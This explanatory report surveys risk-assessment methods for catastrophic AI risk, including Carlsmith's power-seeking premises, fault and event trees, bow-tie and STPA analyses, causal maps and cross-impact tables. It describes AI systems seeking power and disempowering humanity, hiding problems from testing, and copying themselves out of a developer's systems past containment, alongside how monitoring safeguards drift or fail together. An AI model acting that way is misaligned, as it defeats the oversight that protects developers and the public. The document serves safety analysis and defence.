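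Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered scenarios in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it, or a successor, could dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
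- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Several of these conditions branch further. Somebody might build a seed AI by designing something new, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way, so these routes go under an OR gate. Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Barrett and Baum also added to the diagram measures that could reduce the risk, such as boards that review dangerous research. They linked the boards to each type of project separately, because a board might stop a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerges from existing networks.

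Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to their tree, since estimating so many uncertain quantities rigorously would have taken much more research. The tree still shows an earlier problem, which is that nobody knows how some of the safety measures combine. It lists four kinds of measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to training as the AI improves, and anything else. Barrett and Baum marked the junction where these meet "AND/OR?". An AND gate is correct if any one measure is enough, because all four must then fail before the goals become unsafe. An OR gate is correct if all four are necessary, because a single failure then makes the goals unsafe.

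Suppose each of four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The combined probability is 0.8% if all four must fail (an AND gate) and 76% if one failure is enough (an OR gate). The choice of gate would change the answer more than weeks of work on the 30% figure. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version a probability. If the two are equally likely, the average is 38%, but an assessor should also report the two separate results because the average is far from both.

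Analysts can also easily confuse an OR gate with an AND gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail or if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they describe this as the AI becoming superintelligent and nobody containing it. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first wording and 25% under the second.

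### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of a related scenario that does not depend on rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems permanently disempower humanity against its will by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion), they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

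His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming that all the earlier ones are true. The second column below lists those probabilities, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far hold | Chance that the chain ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
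| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
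| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. The table is an event tree with a single harmful ending, and its last column shows how the other 95% is split among the steps. There is about a two-thirds chance that this catastrophe is avoided because either nobody can build the systems in time or building safe ones is not much harder than building unsafe ones.

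Carlsmith set the premise about the difficulty of alignment at 40% partly because developers select systems for their behaviour and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system hid them. He thought smaller warnings would usually come before damage of more than $1 trillion, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, giving people chances to respond. He gave only 40% to the step from such damage to total disempowerment because governments and companies might still contain the systems, though he thought the situation would look dire by then.

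The final premise is partly a moral judgement. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that involuntary disempowerment would ruin humanity's prospects, while Barrett and Baum assume for their analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Two teams could therefore agree about everything the AI systems would do and still report different risks. Each team has to define the outcome at the top of its tree before anyone compares their totals.

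In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report. If he had kept his other original figures but become certain that APS systems were feasible by 2070, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. If he had also become certain about the incentives to build them, it would have risen to 9.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

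### How much the total depends on each premise

Small changes in the premises add up quickly. The last premise stays at 95% in every row below.

| Change to the first five premises | Product |
|---|---|
| Ten points higher (75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 50%) | 12.0% |
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| Ten points lower (55%, 70%, 30%, 55%, 30%) | 1.8% |

If one person put every premise ten points above Carlsmith's estimate and another put every premise ten points below, they could feel that they largely agreed, yet the first would report more than twice his risk and the second about a third of it. Carlsmith got an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%, when he put low and high estimates into every premise. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

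A change of ten percentage points affects the total most when it is made to the step with the lowest probability. Raising only the alignment premise from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25 and brings it to 6.4%, while raising only the incentives premise from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 1.125. A team with limited time should therefore focus on low probability estimates that have a real chance of being wrong. In Carlsmith's argument, these are the estimates for the difficulty of alignment and for the step from serious damage to total disempowerment.

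Raising or lowering the probabilities of all the premises together exaggerates the spread if the errors are unrelated, because some of them would cancel out. An assessor can instead simulate many combinations of values, but Carlsmith tried this and noted that it misses certain kinds of correlation. His own errors could easily be related, because someone who is too optimistic about human competence will probably be too optimistic about testing, warnings and emergency responses.

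### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. By his account, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), people don't adjust the probability of a later stage enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened, and they forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the product towards zero.

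For example, suppose a scenario has eight steps, each with a true probability of 90%, but a cautious assessor says 75% every time because 90% sounds overconfident. The product of the true probabilities is 43%, but the assessor gets 10%, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable. A sceptic could get below 6% just by splitting two of the steps in half and giving each half 75%.

Jeff Kaufman defended his estimate of the chance that people who have their bodies frozen will ever be revived, which Yudkowsky had held up as an egregious case. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages and had wanted the answer to be favourable. He accepts that surprising events are hard to imagine as vividly as one would experience them, so he takes estimates made this way less seriously. But he thinks the method is better than guessing the overall probability directly,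 because it makes people think through every step. He adds that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many potential customers will buy, and that these predictions do fairly well.

The comparison with sales is weaker than it looks. A business can count how many people reach each stage and correct its figures within days, but nobody has ever observed an AI system causing $1 trillion of damage, let alone counted how often such cases get worse. The method may work in sales because of the data, and decomposition may add little without it. Kaufman acknowledges that finding out whether staged estimates generally help would take many more examples, and he asks readers to supply them.

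Carlsmith tested his argument by shortening it to three premises. He gave 65% to the feasibility of APS systems, 35% to the difficulty of alignment and 20% to everything after that. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to about 5%, as he did for the long version, so the extra premises don't seem to have lowered his estimate. This is weak evidence, since he already knew the long version's result and was trying to be consistent. The short version's product is also slightly lower than the long version's, which is strictly inconsistent because removing a condition can't make an outcome less likely. The gap is small enough to come from rounding, but it shows how roughly he had fitted the numbers together.

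Carlsmith's reply to the objection is that a short argument can hide necessary steps. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, all six are still required when an assessor asks only one question about it. This seems right, so the fallacy is a reason to estimate the steps more carefully rather than to avoid them. To do this, an assessor can write a short description of the world in which the earlier steps have happened before estimating the next one. By the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, for example, AI systems have already caused enormous damage and human institutions have failed to prevent it. An assessor who still pictures today's companies and regulators will estimate the probability under the wrong conditions.

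### Other routes to the same end

A chain gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says his total is a lower bound on the risk he set out to estimate, because systems could also seize power without every premise being true. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% total also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as AI that puts too much power in the hands of the wrong people, so a developer that quoted it as "the risk from AI" would be misusing it.

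Leaving out routes to disaster can matter much more than errors in a single premise. If there were three other independent routes, each with a probability of 5%, combining them with Carlsmith's 5.1% through an OR gate would give a total probability of almost 19%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, takes this objection further in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this figure is much too low. In his view, Carlsmith has the structure backwards, because it is survival that requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment, the leading developers have to use the solution, and less careful developers must not deploy something dangerous in the meantime. A failure at any of these points could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

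A tree can legitimately show either the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, and both give the same answer if the numbers are consistent. If safety requires A and B, then disaster happens if either fails. But the framing affects the numbers people give. Someone who says 80% to almost any question would get a 26% chance of disaster when asked about six steps to disaster, but a 74% chance when asked about six steps to safety, because the 26% would then be the chance of safety.

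Soares' version is open to the same criticism as any other long chain, since a pessimist can keep adding conditions for survival. The conditions are also related. A world able to solve alignment in time is probably better than average at getting developers to use the solution, so multiplying the separate probabilities makes survival look less likely than it is. Whether catastrophe requires one failure or several depends on the particular steps. Soares' argument looks strongest where many people could each cause the disaster alone. If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing a system that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. An assessor who considers only one typical developer when estimating Carlsmith's fourth premise will therefore set its probability too low. The argument is weaker for failures that others can repair, and Carlsmith expects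 many early failures to be of that kind.

People are also bad at noticing when a tree leaves something out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. Its main branches covered causes such as the battery and the fuel system, and a final branch covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures out of every hundred belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree without several of the main branches, so the failures from those branches belonged under "all other problems". These participants raised their estimate for that branch by much less than they should have, and gave too many failures to the other branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics made a similar mistake.

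Most adults know something about why cars don't start, and the mechanics dealt with such failures for a living. People assessing AI catastrophes have no comparable experience, so a neat diagram is at least as likely to give them false confidence. The same problem makes it hard for outside reviewers to notice an omission if they see only the finished tree. They have a better chance of noticing it if they write down possible causes before looking at the tree.

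### Steps that share a cause

Suppose three things must happen before a catastrophe: developers deploy misaligned systems, those systems do serious damage, and humans then fail to regain control. All three depend heavily on how difficult alignment is. In an invented example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step's average is 45%, and an assessor who multiplies the three averages gets about 9%.

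The correct answer is much higher. The chance that all three steps happen is 51.2% in the hard world and 0.1% in the easy one, which averages to almost 26%. A chain of conditional probabilities gives the same result if the assessor updates after each step instead of using 45% every time. The first step has a probability of 45%, but once it has happened the world is probably the hard one, so the probability of the second step rises to 72% and that of the third to 79%.

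Shared causes distort estimates about safeguards in the same way. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from one fault that disables both, such as a stolen administrator password, the two fail together more than 5% of the time. Adding a third safeguard that relies on the same password would barely lower that rate.

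A shared cause lowers the combined probability under an OR gate. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 19%, but if both always occur together, the total is 10%. An assessor who doesn't know how the causes are related can still set limits on the combined probability. Under an OR gate, it can't be lower than the probability of the most likely cause or higher than the sum of the causes' probabilities. Under an AND gate, it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely cause. If the decision would be the same anywhere within these limits, the assessor doesn't need to find out how the causes are related.

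When it does matter, a Bayesian network can represent the shared cause directly. This diagram has arrows from each factor to the factors it influences, and the assessor estimates each factor's probability for every combination of its influences. In the example above, "alignment is hard" would have arrows to all three steps. Jackson and colleagues value these networks because they show dependencies openly and can be updated as new evidence arrives. However, the networks can require many estimates. A factor with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated ones are difficult to get from experts.

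Some dependencies don't fit into a tree. For example, one company's accident might lead governments to tighten the rules, which would change how every other company behaves. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple to give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks on their own, because these risks involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors. They think variations of both methods could still be very useful. Trees are better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a copy of an AI can escape from a particular network, than to broad ones, such as how the world will respond to AI by 2070.

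### Three checks on the result

An assessor can first estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly, preferably before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Suppose someone's direct estimate for Carlsmith's scenario is 20%, but their probabilities for its six premises multiply to 5%. They shouldn't simply average the two. To reach about 20%, they would need premise probabilities such as 85%, 90%, 65%, 80%, 55% and 95%. They can then ask which of these higher numbers they believe. If they can't accept any of them, either the direct estimate is too high or they have in mind a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

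Another useful check is to estimate the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, provided that the assessor makes a new list of the conditions for avoiding it. Carlsmith got a 95% chance by negating each of his original premises and subtracting its probability from 100%. This was almost bound to agree with his original estimate, and he doubted that it did much to remove the bias. A better test would have one group list the steps to disaster while another lists what has to go right for the developer to stay safe. The second group might include a condition that the first group missed, such as "no other company copies the system and removes its safeguards".

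Finally, every OR gate should have an explicit branch for "other", just as Kaplan and Garrick wanted a category for unlisted scenarios. Barrett and Baum put such branches throughout their tree. To estimate the probability of this branch, an analyst can suppose that the catastrophe has happened and estimate the chance that it followed one of the listed routes. If that chance is 70% and the listed routes add up to 5.1%, the total is 5.1% divided by 0.7, or 7.3%. Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points imply that his premises cover between 72% and 84% of the catastrophes he was trying to estimate. The experiment with the car suggests that people overestimate how much their listed routes cover.

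An "other" branch can also become too big. The first version of Kaufman's estimate about frozen bodies had so many categories for other problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. Chains of necessary steps need particular care, because leaving out a step makes the catastrophe look too likely, while leaving out a route to it makes it look too unlikely. If most of the final probability comes from "other", the diagram doesn't explain the risk, and more precise estimates for the named branches won't fix that.

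## Testing safeguards and mapping how causes interact

A fault tree or event tree is only as good as the team's understanding of its safeguards and of how events affect each other. Bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) help a team examine its safeguards, and causal mapping and cross-impact analysis help it work out how events affect each other. A small team can draw a bow tie diagram in a day, but a cross-impact analysis can take several months.

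### Bow tie analysis

To draw a bow-tie diagram, the team writes an undesired event in the middle of a page. It lists the causes on the left and, between each cause and the event, places preventive safeguards meant to stop that cause from leading to the event. It lists the consequences on the right, along with reactive safeguards that limit the damage after the event. The lines fan out on both sides, forming the shape of a bow tie. In a fuller version, the team also notes the conditions that could weaken each safeguard and the routine work, such as audits and training, that keeps it effective.

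Koessler and Schuett suggest drawing a bow tie diagram for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The invented example below covers the broader case of any copy of a model leaving the developer's systems.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Safeguard | What could weaken the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | An outsider steals the model | Limits on who can reach the stored model | The company grows and gives access to people who don't need it |
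| Left | An employee takes a copy | Approval by a second person | Colleagues come to treat approval as a formality |
| Left | The model copies itself | Barriers between the model and outside networks | Nobody reviews the barriers when the system changes |
| Right | The copy leaves without anyone noticing | Automatic detection of copies | The team that receives the alerts is too small |
| Right | Somebody uses the copy to do harm | A plan for warning governments and likely targets | Nobody has settled who makes the call |
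| Right | The copy keeps running elsewhere | Agreements with computing companies to find and stop it | The agreements go out of date |

Most of the entries in the last column concern staffing and habits, so testing the model would not reveal them. The team can make someone responsible for each entry and choose a remedy, such as a yearly review of who still needs access.

The last two safeguards both depend on detection, because people can't warn a target about a copy they haven't noticed. The diagram doesn't show this dependence, because a bow tie puts each safeguard on its own straight line. Koessler and Schuett consider the technique unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as competition between developers, and note that it often records what people already know. A bow tie also needs a single event at its centre. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control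 Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against bow ties partly because humans could lose control of AI gradually, without a single event that marks the loss.

For a sudden and clearly defined event, a bow tie diagram takes so little work that a developer has no good reason to skip it. The developer should keep some of these diagrams confidential, since a list of safeguards and their weaknesses would help an attacker.

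### Why five safeguards may protect no better than two

Safeguards that rely on the same administrator password, as in the earlier example, fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest. Nuclear engineers have a simple way to correct for such shared causes. Suppose each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from one cause that disables all of them at once. The chance that they all fail together is then roughly

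$$P_{\text{all fail}} \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n$$

The first term doesn't contain $n$, so adding safeguards can't reduce it. The table uses a failure rate of 10% and the assumption that one failure in ten has the shared cause.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
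| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Five safeguards with a modest shared weakness protect about as well as two independent ones. Adding a sixth would reduce the risk by almost nothing, whereas halving the fraction of failures that are shared, $\beta$, would halve the remaining risk. Nobody knows what $\beta$ is for AI safeguards. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from years of plant records, but an AI developer may have changed its safeguards several times in the past year, so it may not have comparable records.

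Safeguards can also weaken together without any single fault, which Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift. They studied a generic developer that uses an AI agent to write code, and found that one set of company policies shapes how programmers work, what the agent may do, how reviewers check its code and when monitors raise an alarm. Over months, staff allow more exceptions, drop alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of work grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the same pressures for speed and fewer false alarms push them all toward weaker safeguards.

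When several safeguards weaken at once, the effect compounds. If four safeguards each go from failing 10% of the time to failing 20% of the time, the chance that all four fail rises sixteenfold, from 0.01% to 0.16%, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Someone who reviewed only one of the four would see its failure rate double and might accept that. A model upgrade can suddenly weaken safeguards in a similar way, because staff tuned the monitoring to the previous model.

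Carlucci and colleagues identified this drift with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. The method is designed for observing people at work, but they had only public documents, so they haven't confirmed that the drift happens at any developer. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job properly, so it is poorly suited to analysing an AI system that deliberately works against its overseers.

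A developer could check for drift with figures it can already collect. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the AI's activity the monitoring covers, how long staff take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code there is for each reviewer, and how many exceptions are in force and how old they are. Under their proposal, the developer would publish only summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. A team can also list the people, software, budget and assumptions that each safeguard depends on, and look for anything that appears more than once. If a developer has five safeguards that all depend on the same overworked security team, it should probably spend money on that team before it buys a sixth.

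### STPA: how a system can fail when no part is broken

STPA is a systematic way to search for such problems. It grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), she holds that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that are each working as designed. An analysis has four stages.

The team first lists losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved would accept, such as deaths. It then lists hazards, which here means states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In aviation, one hazard is an aircraft flying too close to another. Reversing that hazard gives a constraint that aircraft must keep a safe distance.

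Second, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands, which people or processes receive them, and what information comes back. A controller may be a person, a team or a piece of software. For a released AI model, an incident team might be able to withdraw the model, relying on reports from users and monitoring software, while senior managers control the incident team.

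Third, the team works out how each command could be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the command "withdraw the model".

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The model stays available while people are using it to cause serious harm |
| Giving the command causes harm | The withdrawal cuts off a hospital that had no warning |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team withdraws the model after the harm is done |
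| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The team restores the model before anyone has fixed the problem |

In the fourth stage, the team looks for the causes of each unsafe action. In Koessler and Schuett's aircraft braking example, the crew should brake by hand if the automatic brakes aren't slowing the aircraft enough, but the wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The controllers then have a false picture of what is happening, even if nothing has broken. Carlucci and colleagues found similar reasons why a developer might be too late in ordering an AI agent to stop. The company's decision procedure may take too long, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the person who can act. A fault tree could include either cause, but a team looking for broken parts might never think of them.

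### What STPA has found at AI developers

Few researchers have tried the method on advanced AI, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established hazard analysis in this field as comparatively limited. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a system that other researchers had already covered in a draft safety case. Mylius found human, organisational and technical causes of failure that the draft had not made explicit.

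This was a fairly easy test, because the draft was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and says that other systematic methods might reach similar results. It is fairer to compare STPA with the workshops and internal discussions that developers describe in their safety policies. A workshop can produce the same idea, but nobody can tell afterwards which commands its participants failed to consider, whereas a reviewer can check this in STPA's list of commands.

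Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with FRAM and a related method for examining early plans. They applied this third method to safety policies and laws, and found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. They also mention four duties, including incident reporting and the authority to pause a system, without naming who carries them out. Developers may well have assigned these duties internally. But tests of a model's abilities would not have revealed these gaps, because they concern how the organisation assigns responsibility.

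The inventors of STPA claim that it finds more causes than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that this is still contested, and that STPA may find different causes rather than more. In that case it belongs alongside the older techniques, because a developer that replaced them with STPA could miss as many causes as it gained. The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

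STPA is slow to learn and apply, and it produces a long list of problems without probabilities. Mylius replies that the effort can be modest, citing a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google says that fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote up the trial also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The trial also doesn't show what two engineers could have found in the same time by another method.

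Language models could reduce the labour, since STPA divides the work into many small, similar tasks. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest causes and group them, and warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. A developer that automates its hazard analysis also needs to analyse the tool that performs it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that performs STPA with language models and was then used on its own design. The hazards it found included an unlogged request to the model and a report sent out with unresolved errors.

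Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complicated parts. In the earlier example, the team might apply STPA only to the right-hand side of the bow tie, where several people have to notice a copy, agree what to do and act before the copy spreads.

### Causal mapping

The previous two techniques concentrate on what a developer controls, but many of the pressures on its safeguards come from outside and often influence one another in loops. A causal map can show these influences. To draw one, a group writes down events connected with a problem, clusters related ones, and draws arrows to show which events influence which. It then looks for events with many arrows and for feedback loops, where a chain of arrows returns to its starting point.

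A loop can reinforce itself or correct itself. To tell which, the group marks each arrow with a plus if more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and with a minus if it leads to less. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, reinforces itself, and one with an odd number corrects itself. Suppose early releases by rivals increase the pressure on a developer (plus), which reduces its time for testing (minus). Less testing time leads to more early releases of its own, so this arrow is also a minus. Those releases prompt rivals to release early as well (plus). The loop has two minus signs, so early releases lead to more early releases.

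Early releases may also cause more accidents (plus), leading governments to tighten the rules (plus), which increases testing time (plus) and reduces early releases (minus). This loop has one minus sign, so it tends to slow the race. The map doesn't show which loop is stronger or faster. If governments take three years to respond and developers release models every few months, the second loop may do little until the damage is severe. The group can at least see that its hopes of slowing the race depend on how quickly governments regulate, and can investigate that next.

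In their chapter *Artificial Canaries*, first published in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) used a causal map to look for early signs of major progress in AI. They started from interviews in which 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience described what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. Overcoming each limitation became a milestone that AI would have to reach. An arrow from one milestone to another meant that progress on the first would allow progress on the second.

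A milestone counts as a "canary" if it unlocks many others, or if there is no way around it on the route to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed three:

- The ability to break information into separate, reusable concepts, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning and more.
- Flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old conclusions.
- The ability to reason about things it can't see, such as another person's intentions.

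The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the map far from definitive. In the full procedure, a varied group of experts would draw the map together and vote where they disagreed. The arrows matter more than the milestones because they determine which milestones become canaries.

Language models have since become very good at grammar and much better at mathematics, both of which the map placed after the first canary. If the map is right, the models should already have acquired reusable concepts of the right kind, but researchers still disagree about whether they have. A warning sign is of little use if nobody can tell when it has appeared, so a developer drawing such a map would do better to choose milestones it can test for, even if they are less fundamental.

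Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for calling something a canary, because they would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning. They also acknowledge that a good map of the capabilities AI still lacks could help researchers build them sooner.

Causal mapping is fairly quick, and software lets people contribute remotely and anonymously, which might allow experts from rival companies to work on one map. It is worth doing whenever a team finds that its diagram needs an arrow from an effect back to one of its causes. Koessler and Schuett suggest that developers map how dangerous abilities enable one another, so that evaluators know which to test for first. An ordinary causal map contains no probabilities, so it can't show how likely the causes and effects are.

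### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis quantifies the connections between events. A team lists the events relevant to a problem and uses them as both the rows and columns of a table. Experts estimate how likely each event is, and then how likely it would be if another event happened, taking the others one at a time. Ten events require 10 basic estimates and 90 conditional ones.

The answers have to be consistent, and people's first answers often aren't. Suppose a developer is considering two events over the next year. In event A, a rival releases a model as capable as its own, and in event B, the developer cuts short its planned testing. An expert gives these figures:

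- $P(A) = 40\%$ and $P(B) = 20\%$
- $P(B \mid A) = 40\%$, the chance of shortened testing if the rival releases its model
- $P(A \mid B) = 50\%$, the chance that the rival releases its model, given that the developer shortens testing

Each figure looks reasonable, but Bayes' rule fixes the last one once the other three are in place:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{0.2} = 80\%$$

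The expert's answer of 50% contradicts the earlier estimates, because the chance of both events is 16% when calculated from A but 10% when calculated from B. The rule doesn't show which figure is wrong. The expert could raise the 50% to 80%, lower $P(B \mid A)$ to 25%, or decide that shortened testing is 32% likely overall. The last change would matter most to the developer, because it would mean the company is much more likely to cut its testing than the expert first said. A facilitator should therefore take the contradiction back to the expert rather than let software adjust the numbers until they fit, which would hide the most useful result of the exercise.

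Probability estimates can satisfy Bayes' rule for every pair of events and still be impossible when taken together. Suppose three developers each have an estimated 50% chance of being the sole leader in AI next year. No two can both be the sole leader, so the probability of one leading given that another does is always zero, and every pair satisfies Bayes' rule. But the three chances add up to 150%, which is impossible. Even a table of estimates that passes every consistency check may be wrong.

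Once the table is consistent, a computer can simulate possible futures. In a typical version, it picks an event at random, uses the event's probability to decide whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats this until it has decided every event. After thousands of runs, the team can see which combinations of events are common. The team can also change one estimate, or assume that it releases its model, and see how the results change.

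*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) produced scenarios for the future of AI in this way. Koessler and Schuett report that the scenarios fell into four clusters, each with different risks.

| Progress in AI | Spread of the technology | Wider conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decentralised | Countries protect their own industries and isolate themselves |
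| Moderate | Several centres of power | Power passes from states to the leading AI companies |
| Moderate | Decentralised | Many systems of limited ability work in different parts of the economy |
| Fast | Centralised | Progress begins in a non-Western country |

A developer could check the safeguards in its bow tie diagram against each cluster. A plan that relies on governments to contain a stolen model looks weaker in the second cluster, where states have lost power to companies. The clusters also omit a future that a developer in 2026 would certainly want to examine, in which progress is fast and Western companies lead.

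Catastrophes are especially likely to be left out of such a summary. A future with a 0.01% probability has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 simulated runs. Even in a million runs, it would appear only about 100 times, and an analyst who groups the most common results would probably discard it. The technique can therefore be misleading about existential risk, because the scenarios look comprehensive but the worst ones are missing. To avoid this, the team can assume that a rare event has happened, run the simulation from there, and keep the results separate from the list of likely futures.

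A variant called cross-impact balance analysis uses scores instead of probabilities. Experts rate how strongly one development favours or hinders another. A scenario is consistent if, for each factor, such as the length of testing, it includes the outcome that the rest of the scenario most favours. A scenario that combines a race between developers with lengthy testing would be inconsistent if the experts thought that racing strongly favoured short tests. Scores are easier to give than probabilities, but they don't show how likely a scenario is. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI systems in place of the experts. This saves a lot of time, but if one language model plays the whole panel, its mistakes may appear in every answer, so agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right.

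Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of whether cross-impact analysis makes forecasts more accurate. They recommend it for especially important decisions, such as whether to release a new model, and suggest trying it first with the company's own experts and ready-made software. For most risks, a causal map and a few consistency checks on the most important pairs of events would probably provide much of the benefit in a few days. The full table takes months, so it is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision and the developer is willing to wait.

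## Getting probabilities from experts

Fault trees, Bayesian networks and cross-impact tables all need probabilities. Developers can't look most of these up for an AI catastrophe, so they have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this that analysts already use in fields such as nuclear safety and terrorism research. The structure guards against common problems in meetings, where people understand the question differently, defer to the most senior person, or give a figure without explaining it.

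Expert elicitation can't supply knowledge that the panel doesn't have. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without some data to start from, such as test results or past incidents. They think risk modellers rely on experts partly because existing tests don't measure what a risk model needs, so they want better tests as well as better panels.

### Writing the question and running the panel

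A good question for experts specifies the event, the period, any conditions, and the evidence that will settle it. If they are asked only "How likely is it that our model escapes?", one expert may picture a copy that runs on an outside server for a minute, while another pictures thousands of copies that nobody can find. A better question is whether a copy of the model will run for at least 24 hours during 2027 on a computer outside the company's control, according to an incident report from the company or a government. This version still needs a sentence explaining that an undetected copy would count as a "no", so that the experts know they are estimating reported escapes rather than all escapes.

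Forecasters need an exact definition of existential catastrophe, even though nobody would be alive to score a forecast of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked two groups about existential catastrophe from AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition excludes a scenario in which AI systems take permanent control but leave billions of people alive. Carlsmith's estimate includes that scenario, so the two sets of numbers describe different events.

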